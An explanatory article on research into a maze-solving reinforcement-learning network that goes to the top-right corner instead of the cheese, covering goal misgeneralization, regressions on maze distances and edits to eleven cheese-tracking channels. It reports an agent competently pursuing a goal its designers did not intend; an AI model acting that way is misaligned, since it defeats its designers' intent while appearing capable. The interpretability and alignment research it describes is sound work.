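# Retargeting a maze-solving network by editing its cheese-location activations

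## The maze task, the network and its training

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward when it does what its designers want, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The agent is usually a neural network, which performs a long series of simple calculations using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Because training sets these parameters and no programmer specifies the behaviour, it is hard to tell what goal a network has learned to pursue. It is even harder to find which part of the network represents that goal, if any part does.

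In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that guides a cartoon mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The team, supervised by Alexander Matt Turner, found eleven grids of internal numbers that track the cheese. By overwriting numbers in those grids, without retraining the network, they could partly redirect the mouse to squares they chose. Other researchers had trained the network for an earlier experiment on agents that competently go to the wrong place. Both that history and the geometry of the mazes affect what we can conclude from the edits.

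### The maze

Maze is one of sixteen games in the Procgen Benchmark, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* to test whether agents learn skills that carry over to levels they have not seen. Software generates each level at random, including its layout and background. A mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and can move up, down, left or right. One piece of cheese lies somewhere in the maze. All sixteen games use the same set of fifteen actions, but in Maze some of these duplicate each other or do nothing, so Mini and colleagues count five: the four moves and standing still.

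Mazes range from 3×3 squares to 25×25. The game grid is always 25×25, and solid wall fills the space around smaller mazes. At every step the agent receives a 64×64-pixel colour image of the whole grid from above, so each square is less than three pixels wide. Published illustrations usually crop the padding and redraw the maze more sharply, but the network never receives that version. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) points out that the maze, the mouse and the goal are all visible at each step, so the agent doesn't need to explore to find out where the cheese is.

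An episode is one attempt at one maze and lasts at most 500 steps. The agent earns a reward only by reaching the cheese, which gives 10 points and ends the episode. Scores need careful interpretation because an agent can earn a fair number of points by luck. Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent with its view blanked out to learn what score is trivially achievable. It still averaged 4 points out of 10 at the harder of the game's two difficulty settings, presumably because a mouse can reach the cheese in a small maze by chance.

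The generator lays out the walls with Kruskal's algorithm, a 1956 method for connecting a set of points without redundant links. It starts with every cell walled off from its neighbours and considers the walls between cells in random order. It removes a wall only if no route yet connects the cells on its two sides, and it stops once all the cells are connected. This rule prevents loops, because removing a wall between cells that are already connected would create one. The finished maze therefore has no free-standing sections of wall, and exactly one route without backtracking joins any two squares, since a second route would form a loop with the first.

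This makes the mazes unusually easy to reason about. The mouse never has to choose between a longer and a shorter route. For any destination, exactly one move from each square is right, and every other move leads into a branch from which the mouse will have to come back. The routes from the starting corner to two different destinations share an opening stretch, and unless one destination lies on the way to the other, they split at a single square and never meet again. The mouse's turn at that square shows which of the two destinations it is heading for, or at least which branch. Straight-line distance is a poor guide to walking distance, because two squares on either side of a thin wall may be dozens of steps apart.

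### Training with the cheese in one corner

In the original game, the cheese can be anywhere. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a version where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then tested it in mazes with the cheese placed at random. The agent could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner, where there was no longer any reward.

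Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. In a new environment, the agent still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent does nothing sensible, for instance getting stuck at the first unfamiliar junction. Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly chosen reward. Here the reward was correct, since the designers wanted the mouse to reach the cheese and rewarded only that. The fault lay in the training mazes, where going to the top right earned the same reward as going to the cheese.

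Their formal definition needs a test for whether behaviour is goal-directed. It takes a trajectory $\tau$, the record of an episode, and compares how well two broad hypotheses account for it:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d).$$

The first sum averages the trajectory's probability for an agent pursuing $R$ over possible reward functions $R$. The second is over "devices" $d$, which are fixed rules for reacting to observations without pursuing a goal. The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average.

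Langosco and colleagues tested this on scripted walks through a simple 20×20 grid. Walks that reliably went to the old goal position were classed as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, the same as walks to the correct goal. For walks that moved at random until they reached a memorised path, the probability was 0.0674. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so in the maze the label is based on watching where the mouse goes. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might explain the same behaviour. Their definition also requires only that the agent act as if it had a goal, whether or not anything inside the network stores one.

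*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives an example that helps explain why the two kinds of failure should be separated. In it, an agent plans using a learned model of its world and a learned estimate of what is rewarding. A better world model should make the agent less clumsy in new situations. But if the reward estimate is biased, a better world model can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong thing.

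Varying the cheese's position slightly during training did not remove the problem. Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the cheese placed at random inside a square region at the top right of the maze, and varied the region's size. Agents trained with larger regions did better in fully random mazes, but they kept using location as a substitute for the cheese until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. Much less variation was needed in CoinRun, a Procgen platform game where the coin normally sits at the far right end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that the training objective also matters: goal misgeneralization can survive training that approximately maximises average reward, but not training that minimises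 the worst expected shortfall from the best achievable reward. In the paper's grid-world experiments, existing methods based on minimising this shortfall resisted the failure better, though they did not always find the policy that the theory requires.

Mini and colleagues count fifteen maze networks from the Langosco experiment, one for each region size from 1×1 to 15×15. They edited the one trained with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. They picked it because it misgeneralizes, because it is large enough to be challenging to understand, and because a maze is easy to draw and its trade-offs are spatial. With a region this large, a mouse that always walked to the corner square and stopped there would often have gone unrewarded in training, so training gave some reward for responding to the cheese itself, at least over the last few steps. In the smallest mazes, a 5×5 region also covers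 the whole maze. It is therefore not very surprising that the trained network heads for the cheese in some test mazes and for the top right in others.

Training ran for 200 million steps over 100,000 generated mazes. Having that many mazes makes overfitting less of a concern. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents in almost all Procgen games overfit badly to small sets of levels, and that closing the performance gap between familiar and new levels could take as many as 10,000 levels, a tenth of the number used here. Langosco and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes moves more likely when they turn out better than expected, while limiting how far any one update can shift the agent's behaviour. They discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so cheese reached after 100 steps was worth about 9.05 points instead of 10. This gave the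 mouse a mild incentive to take direct routes.

Chance affects what such training produces. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) revisited that experiment with the same code and network design and found that on the order of 1 agent in 500 was an outlier in how it learned to solve the task. Mini and colleagues mostly study a single trained network, which is one draw from such a distribution.

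### From picture to move

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Its design follows IMPALA, an architecture that Lasse Espeholt and colleagues published in 2018. The network takes the picture as three 64×64 grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue.

A convolutional layer turns one stack of grids, called channels, into another. It computes the number at each position in an output channel as a weighted sum of the input numbers near that position, across all the input channels. Each output channel has its own set of weights, which the layer applies at every position. The numbers in the channels, computed as the network processes an image, are called activations. They change from image to image, while the network's parameters, including these weights, stay fixed once training ends. Because the weights are the same at every position, a channel that responds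 to a cheese-coloured blob at the left of the image will also respond to one at the right. The response shifts across the grid as the cheese does, so one can read the channel as a coarse map of the maze.

The layers come in three groups, or IMPALA blocks, and each block works as follows.

1. A convolution produces a new stack of channels.
2. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small window, which halves the width and height of every channel.
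3. Two residual blocks follow. Each passes its input through two more convolutions, setting negative numbers to zero before each one, and then adds the result back onto the input.

Each block therefore has five convolutions, for fifteen in total, and the channels shrink from 64×64 to 32×32, 16×16 and finally 8×8. Because the third step adds its input back to its output, the information already in a channel can pass to later layers even if the convolutions in that step contribute little.

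About halfway through the network, the first residual block of the second IMPALA block outputs 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 in total. Mini and colleagues found that eleven of these channels track the cheese. Each 16×16 channel covers the 25×25 game grid, so each activation corresponds to a patch a little over one and a half squares across, not to a single square of the maze.

Convolutions carry information only between neighbouring positions, so a wall in one corner can influence activations in the opposite corner only after many layers. After the third block, the network flattens the remaining activations into one long list and passes it to a fully connected layer, where every output depends on every entry and so on the whole maze. By then, the network may already have done much of the work of turning locations into directions. *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze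 solving policy*, a capstone project from the ARENA training programme, looked at the last convolutional layer of the same network and found many channels that were easy to interpret as directions such as "go up" or "go left". Following those channels led to the cheese when it was in the top-right 5×5 region, but when it was elsewhere, they often marked the way to the top right instead.

The final step produces fifteen scores $z_a$, one for each button, and converts them into probabilities:

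$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}},$$

where $s$ is the current picture. Adding up the buttons that have the same effect leaves a probability for each of the four moves and for standing still. This rule $\pi$, which takes a picture and returns a probability for each move, is the policy. The game then draws the actual move at random according to those probabilities, so the same mouse in the same maze may take different paths on different attempts.

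A second output, the value head, estimates how much reward is still to come. PPO uses this estimate during training, but the agent doesn't use it to choose moves, and it can be misleading about what the policy pursues. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The value estimate peaked just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

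The original IMPALA design includes recurrent components, which carry information from one step to the next. Langosco and colleagues left them out and gave the network only the current frame. This makes little difference in an ordinary maze. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents without memory do about as well as agents with it on the default Procgen games. To make memory necessary, they had to build a variant of Maze in which the agent sees only a small patch around itself.

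The maze network chooses each move from the current picture alone, so the same picture always gives the same probabilities, however the mouse got there. The network keeps no plan from earlier steps and no record of corridors already tried. When a mouse walks forty squares to the cheese, it does so because forty separate computations, each on a slightly different picture, favoured the correct move. If the policy favours "right" on one square and "left" on the next, the mouse will move back and forth between them until the policy samples a less likely move that takes it elsewhere or the episode ends.

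The network computes all its activations from scratch for each picture. A researcher can therefore put the mouse on any open square and run the network once to see what it would do there, without playing out an episode. For the same reason, an edit to an activation lasts only one step, so steering the mouse along a whole route requires repeating the edit at every square on the way.

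## Where the agent goes when nothing is edited

To judge an edit, we need to know where the mouse goes without one. A mouse that walks to the upper right after an edit aimed there may only be going where it usually goes.

### The decision square

The mouse's path often doesn't show what it is heading for. If the cheese lies on the route to the top-right corner, a mouse heading for either one walks through the same squares. Mini and colleagues therefore analyse mazes with a decision square, the one square where the mouse has to choose between the route to the cheese and the route to the corner.

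The researchers drew 10,000 maze seeds at random (a seed is the number the game uses to generate a particular maze) and recorded one attempt at each maze. They discarded mazes without a decision square and those with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, where it had always been during training. Cheese there would have been a poor test of behaviour in new conditions, and it would probably have been only a few steps from the decision square. This left 5,239 mazes.

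The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes where doing so meant leaving the route to the corner. Mini and colleagues reported 69.1% in an earlier online account of the same network. They chose this network because it misgeneralizes, yet it still gets the cheese in most of these mazes. Some of these successes must be luck. The 71.4% also counts any arrival within the episode, even if the mouse first took the wrong turn and came back, so it is not the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square.

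Results vary widely between mazes around this average. *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports a harder test that placed the cheese exactly in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes, each 15×15 squares. The unedited mouse found it in about 40% of them. Its success rate was extremely low in 25×25 mazes with the cheese in the same corner.

### The pull towards the top right

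A single attempt is a noisy record of the policy, because the game draws each move at random. Mini and colleagues get a steadier view from vector field plots. They place the mouse on each open square $s$ in turn, run the network once, and draw an arrow for the average move:

$$\big(\pi(\text{right}\mid s)-\pi(\text{left}\mid s),\;\; \pi(\text{up}\mid s)-\pi(\text{down}\mid s)\big).$$

A long arrow means that the policy strongly favours one direction. A short arrow may mean that the policy favours standing still or that it splits its probability evenly between left and right.

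In a typical plot, arrows close to the cheese lead to it, and arrows elsewhere follow a path towards the top right. The area where the cheese attracts the mouse can be very small. In one maze, a mouse only three squares north of the cheese heads to the top right instead.

"The top right" is also only a rough description of where the mouse ends up. In some mazes the arrows converge on a spot well short of the corner, and in a few the mouse goes neither to the corner nor to the cheese. Changing the walls so that the mouse can reach a higher point at the extreme top right strengthens the attraction. Mini and colleagues had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first they dismissed mazes that fitted neither as exceptions. They later decided this was a mistake and that the network's goals are richer than those two. They also acknowledge that they chose the illustrated mazes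 because they were interesting, which makes corner-seeking look more common than it is. The plots are good evidence that each kind of behaviour occurs, but not of how often it occurs or in which mazes to expect it.

### Straight-line and route distance

Mini and colleagues used regression with two measures of distance. Straight-line distance ignores the maze's walls, while route distance is the number of moves the mouse needs.

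Which of them predicts the mouse's choice matters because an agent that simply maximised discounted reward would have no use for straight-line distance. Suppose that reaching the cheese, $C$, is worth $A$ to the agent, that reaching the corner, $T$, is worth $B$, and that $\gamma$ is the discount factor per step (0.999 in training). At the decision square $D$, such an agent goes for the cheese when

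$$A\,\gamma^{\,d_{\rm route}(D,C)} > B\,\gamma^{\,d_{\rm route}(D,T)}.$$

This rule uses only route distances. If straight-line distance still had an effect after controlling for route distance, that would suggest the network responds to how close the cheese looks in the image, even when the path to it is long. Turner proposed looking for this effect before the project began, so the idea did not come from seeing the results.

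The team used logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome as a weighted sum of the predictors. They added a penalty on large weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful predictors towards zero. They fitted each regression on 80% of the mazes and measured its accuracy on the rest, repeating this with different random splits. Always guessing "reaches the cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. Each of the ten distances, used alone, had the following accuracy.

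| Distance between | Straight-line | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese and top-right 5×5 region | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Cheese and top-right square | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Cheese and decision square | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Decision square and top-right square | 71.2% | 70.9% |
| Decision square and top-right 5×5 region | 70.8% | 70.8% |

An eleventh variable, the cheese's distance from the bottom-left corner of the whole 25×25 game grid, reached 71.3%. Six variables beat the constant guess, all distances from the cheese to something else. For each, a greater distance made the mouse less likely to get the cheese.

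The other five variables may still affect where the agent goes. Accuracy depends only on whether each predicted probability falls on the right side of 50%. If a variable moved the chance of reaching the cheese between 60% and 80%, the regression would still predict "cheese" every time and score no better than the constant guess.

### Which predictors survive

The six useful variables overlap heavily. Across these mazes, the straight-line and route distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. The standard measure of such overlap is the variance inflation factor,

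$$\mathrm{VIF}_j=\frac{1}{1-R_j^2},$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of the variation in predictor $j$ that the other predictors account for. Values above 4 are a warning sign. All six exceeded 5, and the two straight-line distances from the cheese to the top right scored about 108, meaning that the other predictors account for 99% of the variation in each. A regression can then trade one variable off against its near-duplicate, and the individual weights, even their signs, may mean very little.

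Mini and colleagues dealt with this by checking which signs stayed put. A regression on all six variables had an accuracy of 84.1%. Across 2,000 random splits of the data, only three variables kept the same sign throughout, and the same three held their signs in regressions on 200 random subsets of the six. With $p$ as the probability of reaching the cheese, these three variables give

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=1.355-1.405\,x_1-0.577\,x_2-0.516\,x_3,$$

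where $x_1$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, $x_2$ the route distance from the decision square to the cheese, and $x_3$ the straight-line distance between those same two squares. This regression is right 82.4% of the time.

The distances must have been rescaled, because with raw counts of squares the equation would predict that the mouse almost never succeeds. If they were measured in standard deviations from the average, as is usual, the equation gives the mouse about an 80% chance in a maze where all three distances are average. That falls to about 49% if the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner. Mini and colleagues advise against relying on the sizes of the weights and put more trust in their signs.

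Removing one variable at a time shows how much each contributes once the regression has the other two.

| Variable removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight-line | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, route | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight-line | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner clearly matters most. Mini and colleagues illustrate its effect with two mazes. In one, the cheese is near the top right and the mouse detours four squares to reach it. In the other, the cheese is farther from the corner and the mouse skips it, although the detour would be only two squares. Maze size might explain part of the statistical effect, since cheese can be far from the corner only in a large maze, where there are also more places to take a wrong turn. But the distance from the decision square to the corner should also tend to grow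 with maze size, and that distance predicted nothing on its own.

The evidence for route distance is also good, although the regression alone would not settle it. Before the team published any results, Turner, posting as TurnTrout, invited readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to guess what the team would find. One question was whether any effect of route distance would just be the result of random errors accumulating over more steps. If the policy gives the correct move a probability of 0.95 at each step, the mouse completes a 10-step route without error 60% of the time and a 30-step route only 21% of the time. Longer routes would then have lower success rates even if the mouse's preference at the decision square never changed.

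To get around this, Mini and colleagues altered a maze by hand to lengthen the route from the decision square to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances. The policy became far less likely to pursue the cheese, and the change was visible in the arrow at the decision square, before any later mistakes could matter. They illustrate this with one pair of mazes but found the effect reliable when they made similar changes to others.

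The evidence that the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese matters is much weaker. Removing it lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven mazes in a validation set of roughly 1,050. When the team repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 attempts, removing it did not lower accuracy.

Results from the other Langosco networks support the same conclusion. Mini and colleagues ran the three-variable regression on thirteen networks, whose training regions ranged from 3×3 to 15×15, using about 550 mazes for each. The weights on the distance from cheese to corner and on route distance were negative for all thirteen. The weight on straight-line distance to the cheese was negative for nine, zero for three and positive for one, and it was most negative for the 5×5 network that they chose to study. For that network, straight-line distance looked about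 twice as important as route distance in the smaller sample, but about equally important in the full sample. Such instability is expected when two predictors overlap so much. In the main text, Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese triggers the agent to pursue it. They are more cautious about straight-line distance in their appendix, which seems right.

### Several goals or one imperfect rule

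Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues multiple goals depending on context. They reason that if a few features of the maze predict whether the mouse gets the cheese, the network isn't choosing between cheese and corner at random. The regression supports this narrower claim, since it makes a bit over a third fewer errors than the constant guess. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the moves are partly random.

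But we can't infer the number of goals from predictability, because a single fixed rule that responds to the layout of the maze would also be predictable from the layout. Some readers who answered TurnTrout's questions predicted simple rules. One, who had already talked to the team about its results, guessed that the mouse would generally go right, but would navigate to the cheese when within about five squares of it. Another expected the mouse to go to the cheese within some threshold distance and to the top right otherwise. Asked to choose between a single objective, several context-dependent goals and something weirder, the second reader gave 99% to something weirder.

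The discounting rule set out earlier is the simplest version of a single-objective account, and part of the evidence fits it better than Mini and colleagues suggest. In their earlier regression, the mouse was more likely to get the cheese when the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right region was greater. They had expected the opposite and suspected a statistical artefact. But the discounting rule predicts this result, because a corner that is farther away is worth less.

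The later six-variable regression contains a similar result. The route from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square, so

$$d_{\rm route}(C,T)=d_{\rm route}(C,D)+d_{\rm route}(D,T).$$

With $d_{\rm route}(C,D)$ held fixed, a longer route from cheese to corner must come from a longer route between the decision square and the corner. The weight on the cheese-to-corner route was positive (1.142), which again means that the agent is more likely to go to the cheese when the corner is farther away. But the predictors are so correlated that the sign could be due to chance.

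However, the discounting rule can't explain the strongest result, that the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner matters. A more complex single objective might explain it. Suppose the agent got a fixed reward for the cheese and a little reward for each step it spent near the top right. It would then give up less reward by fetching cheese near the corner than by fetching cheese far away. The team raised this possibility but doubted it would hold up against detailed predictions, and left the test for later.

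A different single-rule account comes from the direction signals that *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* found in the last convolutional layer. One channel there acts as a "go right" signal. The analysis covered 25×25 mazes in which the mouse was on the decision square and this signal was strong. When the cheese was in the top-right 5×5 squares, it lay to the right in 98% of mazes, and the policy's most likely move was also right in 98%. When the cheese was elsewhere, it lay to the right in only 33%, but the most likely move was still right in 98%.

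The later layers appear to treat the signal the same way whether or not it leads to the cheese. On this account, the network has a collection of direction detectors that were accurate in training and become less reliable as the cheese gets farther from the top right, rather than a cheese goal that it switches for a corner goal. That would also explain why the distance from cheese to corner is such a good predictor. The comparison covers only cases where the signal was strong, and it does not rule out separate cheese and corner signals earlier in the network.

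We can't decide between these accounts from behaviour in unedited mazes. A rule that adds a pull towards the cheese to a pull towards the corner makes the same predictions whether we describe it as two goals of varying strength or as one formula with two terms. The researchers measured the distances in the regression, but the network may not compute any of them. It may respond to something correlated with them, such as the number of forks on the way to the cheese. The hand-altered mazes show only that changing the walls changes the move. A network that stored the cheese's location and worked out a route to it could respond this way, and so could one that had only direction detectors. The two networks would respond differently if we changed a stored location but kept the picture the same.

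## Finding the channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues examined a single layer and picked out by eye eleven of its 128 channels that appeared to track the cheese. They then tested whether those channels influence the mouse's moves as a record of the cheese's location should.

### Why this layer

The layer is about halfway through the network, after eight of its fifteen convolutions. The researchers arrived at it through an earlier experiment rather than a systematic comparison of layers. They had run the network on two pictures of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, and recorded the difference in activations. Subtracting that difference at this layer made the mouse ignore the cheese most of the time, so something there evidently mattered for cheese-seeking. The same may be true of many other layers. One reader of Mini and colleagues' online account expected the subtraction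 to work almost anywhere before the network starts computing moves, since doing it on the input picture would erase the cheese.

No connection bypasses this layer, so the later layers depend only on its activations. If the cheese's position affects the mouse's move, these activations must therefore encode that position in some form.

The layer also comes early enough that information has not spread across the whole image. Cheese in the middle of the image can affect only a 10×10 block of the 16×16 positions in a channel, and cheese in the top-left corner only a 5×5 block. Each activation therefore depends on a region at most about two-thirds as wide as the game grid, so no single activation can reflect a route that runs from one side of a large maze to the other.

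### Picking channels by eye

Mini built a maze editor, and Turner built a display of the activations that updated with each edit. With these tools, Grietzer went through the channels that changed when the cheese was present and noticed channel 55. Its activations were positive around the cheese, typically about 0.6, and mostly negative elsewhere, typically about −0.2. Moving the cheese left also moved the positive patch left.

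Grietzer then set all of channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes. This reliably but only slightly weakened the mouse's attraction to the cheese, and he saw no other effect on its behaviour. The result was a first sign that the channel mattered and that the network could work fairly well without it.

Grietzer and Turner next looked through all 128 channels for others with a patch that followed the cheese. They found eleven in total: channels 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. Mini and colleagues illustrate each one with the cheese in several places, so readers can check the choices. But they set no numerical threshold, and they don't report how closely each channel follows the cheese or which channels narrowly missed the list.

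The eleven channels differ in how they affect the mouse. Channel 42 seemed to influence it only in certain parts of the maze. In reply to a reader, Mini and colleagues suggested that channels such as 42 and 88 feed separate computations, each of which encourages the mouse to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. For one set of later edits, they used only seven channels they called "effective", leaving out 7, 42, 44 and 99. A channel can evidently track the cheese clearly without much influencing the mouse's next move.

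### Swapping in activations from another maze

A patch that follows the cheese could also carry other information, such as the arrangement of walls nearby. Mini and colleagues therefore tested the stricter hypothesis that the eleven channels depend only on where the cheese is in the picture, while the other 117 may depend on anything. They adapted the test from causal scrubbing, a method that Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. The method is based on the idea that if part of a network uses only one feature of the input, randomising every other feature should not change what that part contributes.

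For each of 30 mazes, the procedure went as follows.

1. Put the mouse on every open square in turn, run the network, and record the probability of each move.
2. Generate a second maze with the cheese in the same place but an otherwise random layout, and record its activations.
3. Run the network on the original maze again. At the chosen layer, replace the eleven channels with their values from the second maze, then let the network finish its calculation.
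4. Measure how much the move probabilities changed, averaged over all open squares.
5. Repeat the replacement with activations from a random maze, where the cheese can be anywhere.

This replacement is called resampling. If the hypothesis is right, resampling from a random maze should change the mouse's behaviour, but resampling from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not. As a control, the researchers also resampled eleven channels drawn at random from the other 117.

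| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The figures are average changes in move probabilities. Mini and colleagues describe the measure both as an average absolute difference and as the total variation distance,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\right|,$$

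where $\pi'$ is the policy after the replacement. Averaging over the five actions would give a number 2.5 times smaller than this formula does, so the absolute sizes are a little uncertain. The comparisons within the table are not affected.

The table supports part of the hypothesis, because the cheese's location in the other maze matters for the cheese channels but makes almost no difference for random channels. However, the strict version predicts a change of zero in the top-left cell, and the actual change is about 70% as large as the one beside it and larger than either figure for random channels. Turner thought the results were somewhat weaker than the hypothesis suggests.

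The researchers' main explanation is that they had probably selected channels with an unusually strong influence on the policy, so disturbing them in any way has a larger effect. A comparison of two single channels also suggests this. Resampling channel 55 changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and by 0.31% with it in a random place. For channel 52, which they picked at random, both figures were 0.06%. Their explanation accounts for the cheese channels having larger effects than random ones, but resampling a channel that depended only on the cheese's position would have changed nothing with the cheese in the same place.

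The mouse's position may account for some of the remainder. The researchers took the replacement activations from a single picture of the other maze, with the mouse in one place, and used them for every mouse position in the original maze. If the eleven channels carry even a little information about where the mouse is, resampling would have corrupted it.

The measure is also rather blunt because it averages over every open square, and the mouse has little to decide on most squares in a corridor. A reader of Mini and colleagues' online account pointed out that a few important changes could be lost among many trivial ones, and suggested calculating where the mouse would end up in the long run instead.

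In their later paper, Mini and colleagues handled this problem more simply by looking only at decision squares. Across 200 mazes, they checked how often resampling the eleven channels changed the policy's most likely move there. The move changed in 40% of cases when the replacement activations came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, and it is the best quantitative evidence that the eleven channels affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location. The channels also carry other information, as the researchers acknowledge, because resampling sometimes changed the move even when the cheese's location was the same. The researchers don't report this measure for random channels.

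The 40% should be read against a maximum below 100%. The route to the new cheese location may start with the same move as the route to the old one, in which case even a perfect replacement would change nothing. The unedited network also often ignores real cheese, so it may ignore a signal that the cheese is somewhere far from the top right.

Another difficulty is that resampling from a maze with the cheese elsewhere both removes the signal at the cheese's real position and adds one at another. A mouse that was about to turn towards the cheese might head for the top-right corner just because the original signal is gone. The decision-square test would count that as a changed move, even if the new signal had no influence.

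Mini and colleagues illustrate resampling in three mazes of each of several sizes, using replacement activations from source mazes with the cheese at the top right and at the bottom right. When the cheese in the source mazes was at the top right, near its training location, the mouse went to the top right. This result is hard to interpret because the mouse tends to go there anyway. When the cheese in the source mazes was at the bottom right, the mouse usually still went to the top right. We would expect this if the network treated the signal like real cheese in an unattractive place, but also if the signal had vanished. Resampling therefore shows that the network uses cheese information in these channels, but it is weaker evidence that the mouse will follow that information to a new place.

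### Cheese information outside the eleven channels

Mini and colleagues concluded that the eleven channels do not carry all of the network's information about the cheese's position. Their main evidence is that the unedited network was more likely to take the mouse to a chosen square when the cheese was moved there than the edited network was when the channels were edited to mark that square. If the channels carried all the information, they argue, the edits would probably have worked just as well.

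This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The edits set a single activation in each channel to a fixed value, which only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces. This crudeness, rather than missing channels, could explain some of the gap. A cleaner comparison would copy all the activations in the eleven channels from a maze with the cheese on the chosen square.

Since nothing bypasses the layer, any missing information has to be in the other 117 channels. The random-channel control doesn't rule this out, even though changing the cheese's position made no difference there, because it could easily miss a small number of relevant channels. If five of the 117 tracked the cheese, a random set of eleven would include none of them about 60% of the time. Even when the set did include one, the eleven known channels would still have carried the correct position.

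A layer can also contain information that isn't visible in any single channel. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied the first convolutional layer of a maze network trained in the Langosco experiment. They found channels that responded to walls, paths and corners, but none that obviously picked out the cheese. They then grouped positions in the image by their activations across all the channels at once, and each resulting class related to the mouse, the cheese, straight paths or corners. The mouse's positions were too scattered to form a single group, and the cheese's were similarly scattered, but they could still identify both by comparing the classes with the input image.

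Trim and Grayston learned much less from the same method at the layer with the eleven channels, where their clustering algorithm put most positions into one large group and left the rest in groups of one. They suggest that the layer might use different combinations of channels for different kinds of information, which a single grouping of positions would not reveal. They also found no channel focused on the cheese at a convolution in the second IMPALA block, and took this as support for the earlier finding that such channels appear deeper in the network. This observation is hard to rely on because their text describes channels that respond near the mouse, while the caption to the same images describes a region around the cheese.

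*Exploring shard-like behavior* offers broader evidence of redundancy in a maze agent. The study used probes, simple models trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations, and found that all layers consistently encode the presence of cheese. However, encoding whether cheese is present requires less information than encoding where it is, and a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. The study also found that the cheese affected the agent's behaviour only within a limited area around it.

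Signals related to the cheese are also spread across many channels in the last convolutional layer. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* found direction signals there, including channel 121 for "go up". Setting that channel to zero raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52% in mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful. In another maze, setting sixteen of the most important channels to zero changed many of the policy's probabilities, but the mouse still headed for the cheese. Channels are numbered separately in each layer, so channel 7 in that study, which signals "up or right", is unrelated to channel 7 among the eleven.

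Redundancy can hide the effect of an edit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigated a grid. The researchers replaced its activations with those from a version of the task in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and the correct move was different. Replacing them at any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 runs, but replacing them at every layer always did. Presumably later layers could recover the original position from parts of the text that the single-layer edit had left alone. The maze network is easier to edit because its later layers have no other source for the cheese's position.

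### Single channels in other game-playing networks

None of these studies repeated the search for cheese channels at the middle layer with a numerical criterion, so the list of eleven is still the one Grietzer and Turner drew up. Work on other games helps address whether it makes sense to look for single channels at all. Many researchers expect one channel to mix several unrelated meanings, and they often train a sparse autoencoder to separate them. This second network re-expresses the activations as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

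In at least one case, autoencoder features worked slightly worse than individual channels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) compared how well each identified the moves of an agent playing a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The autoencoder features had a 5.9% lower F1 score on average, a measure that combines the rates of false alarms and misses. Probes that could use every channel did about as well as single channels.

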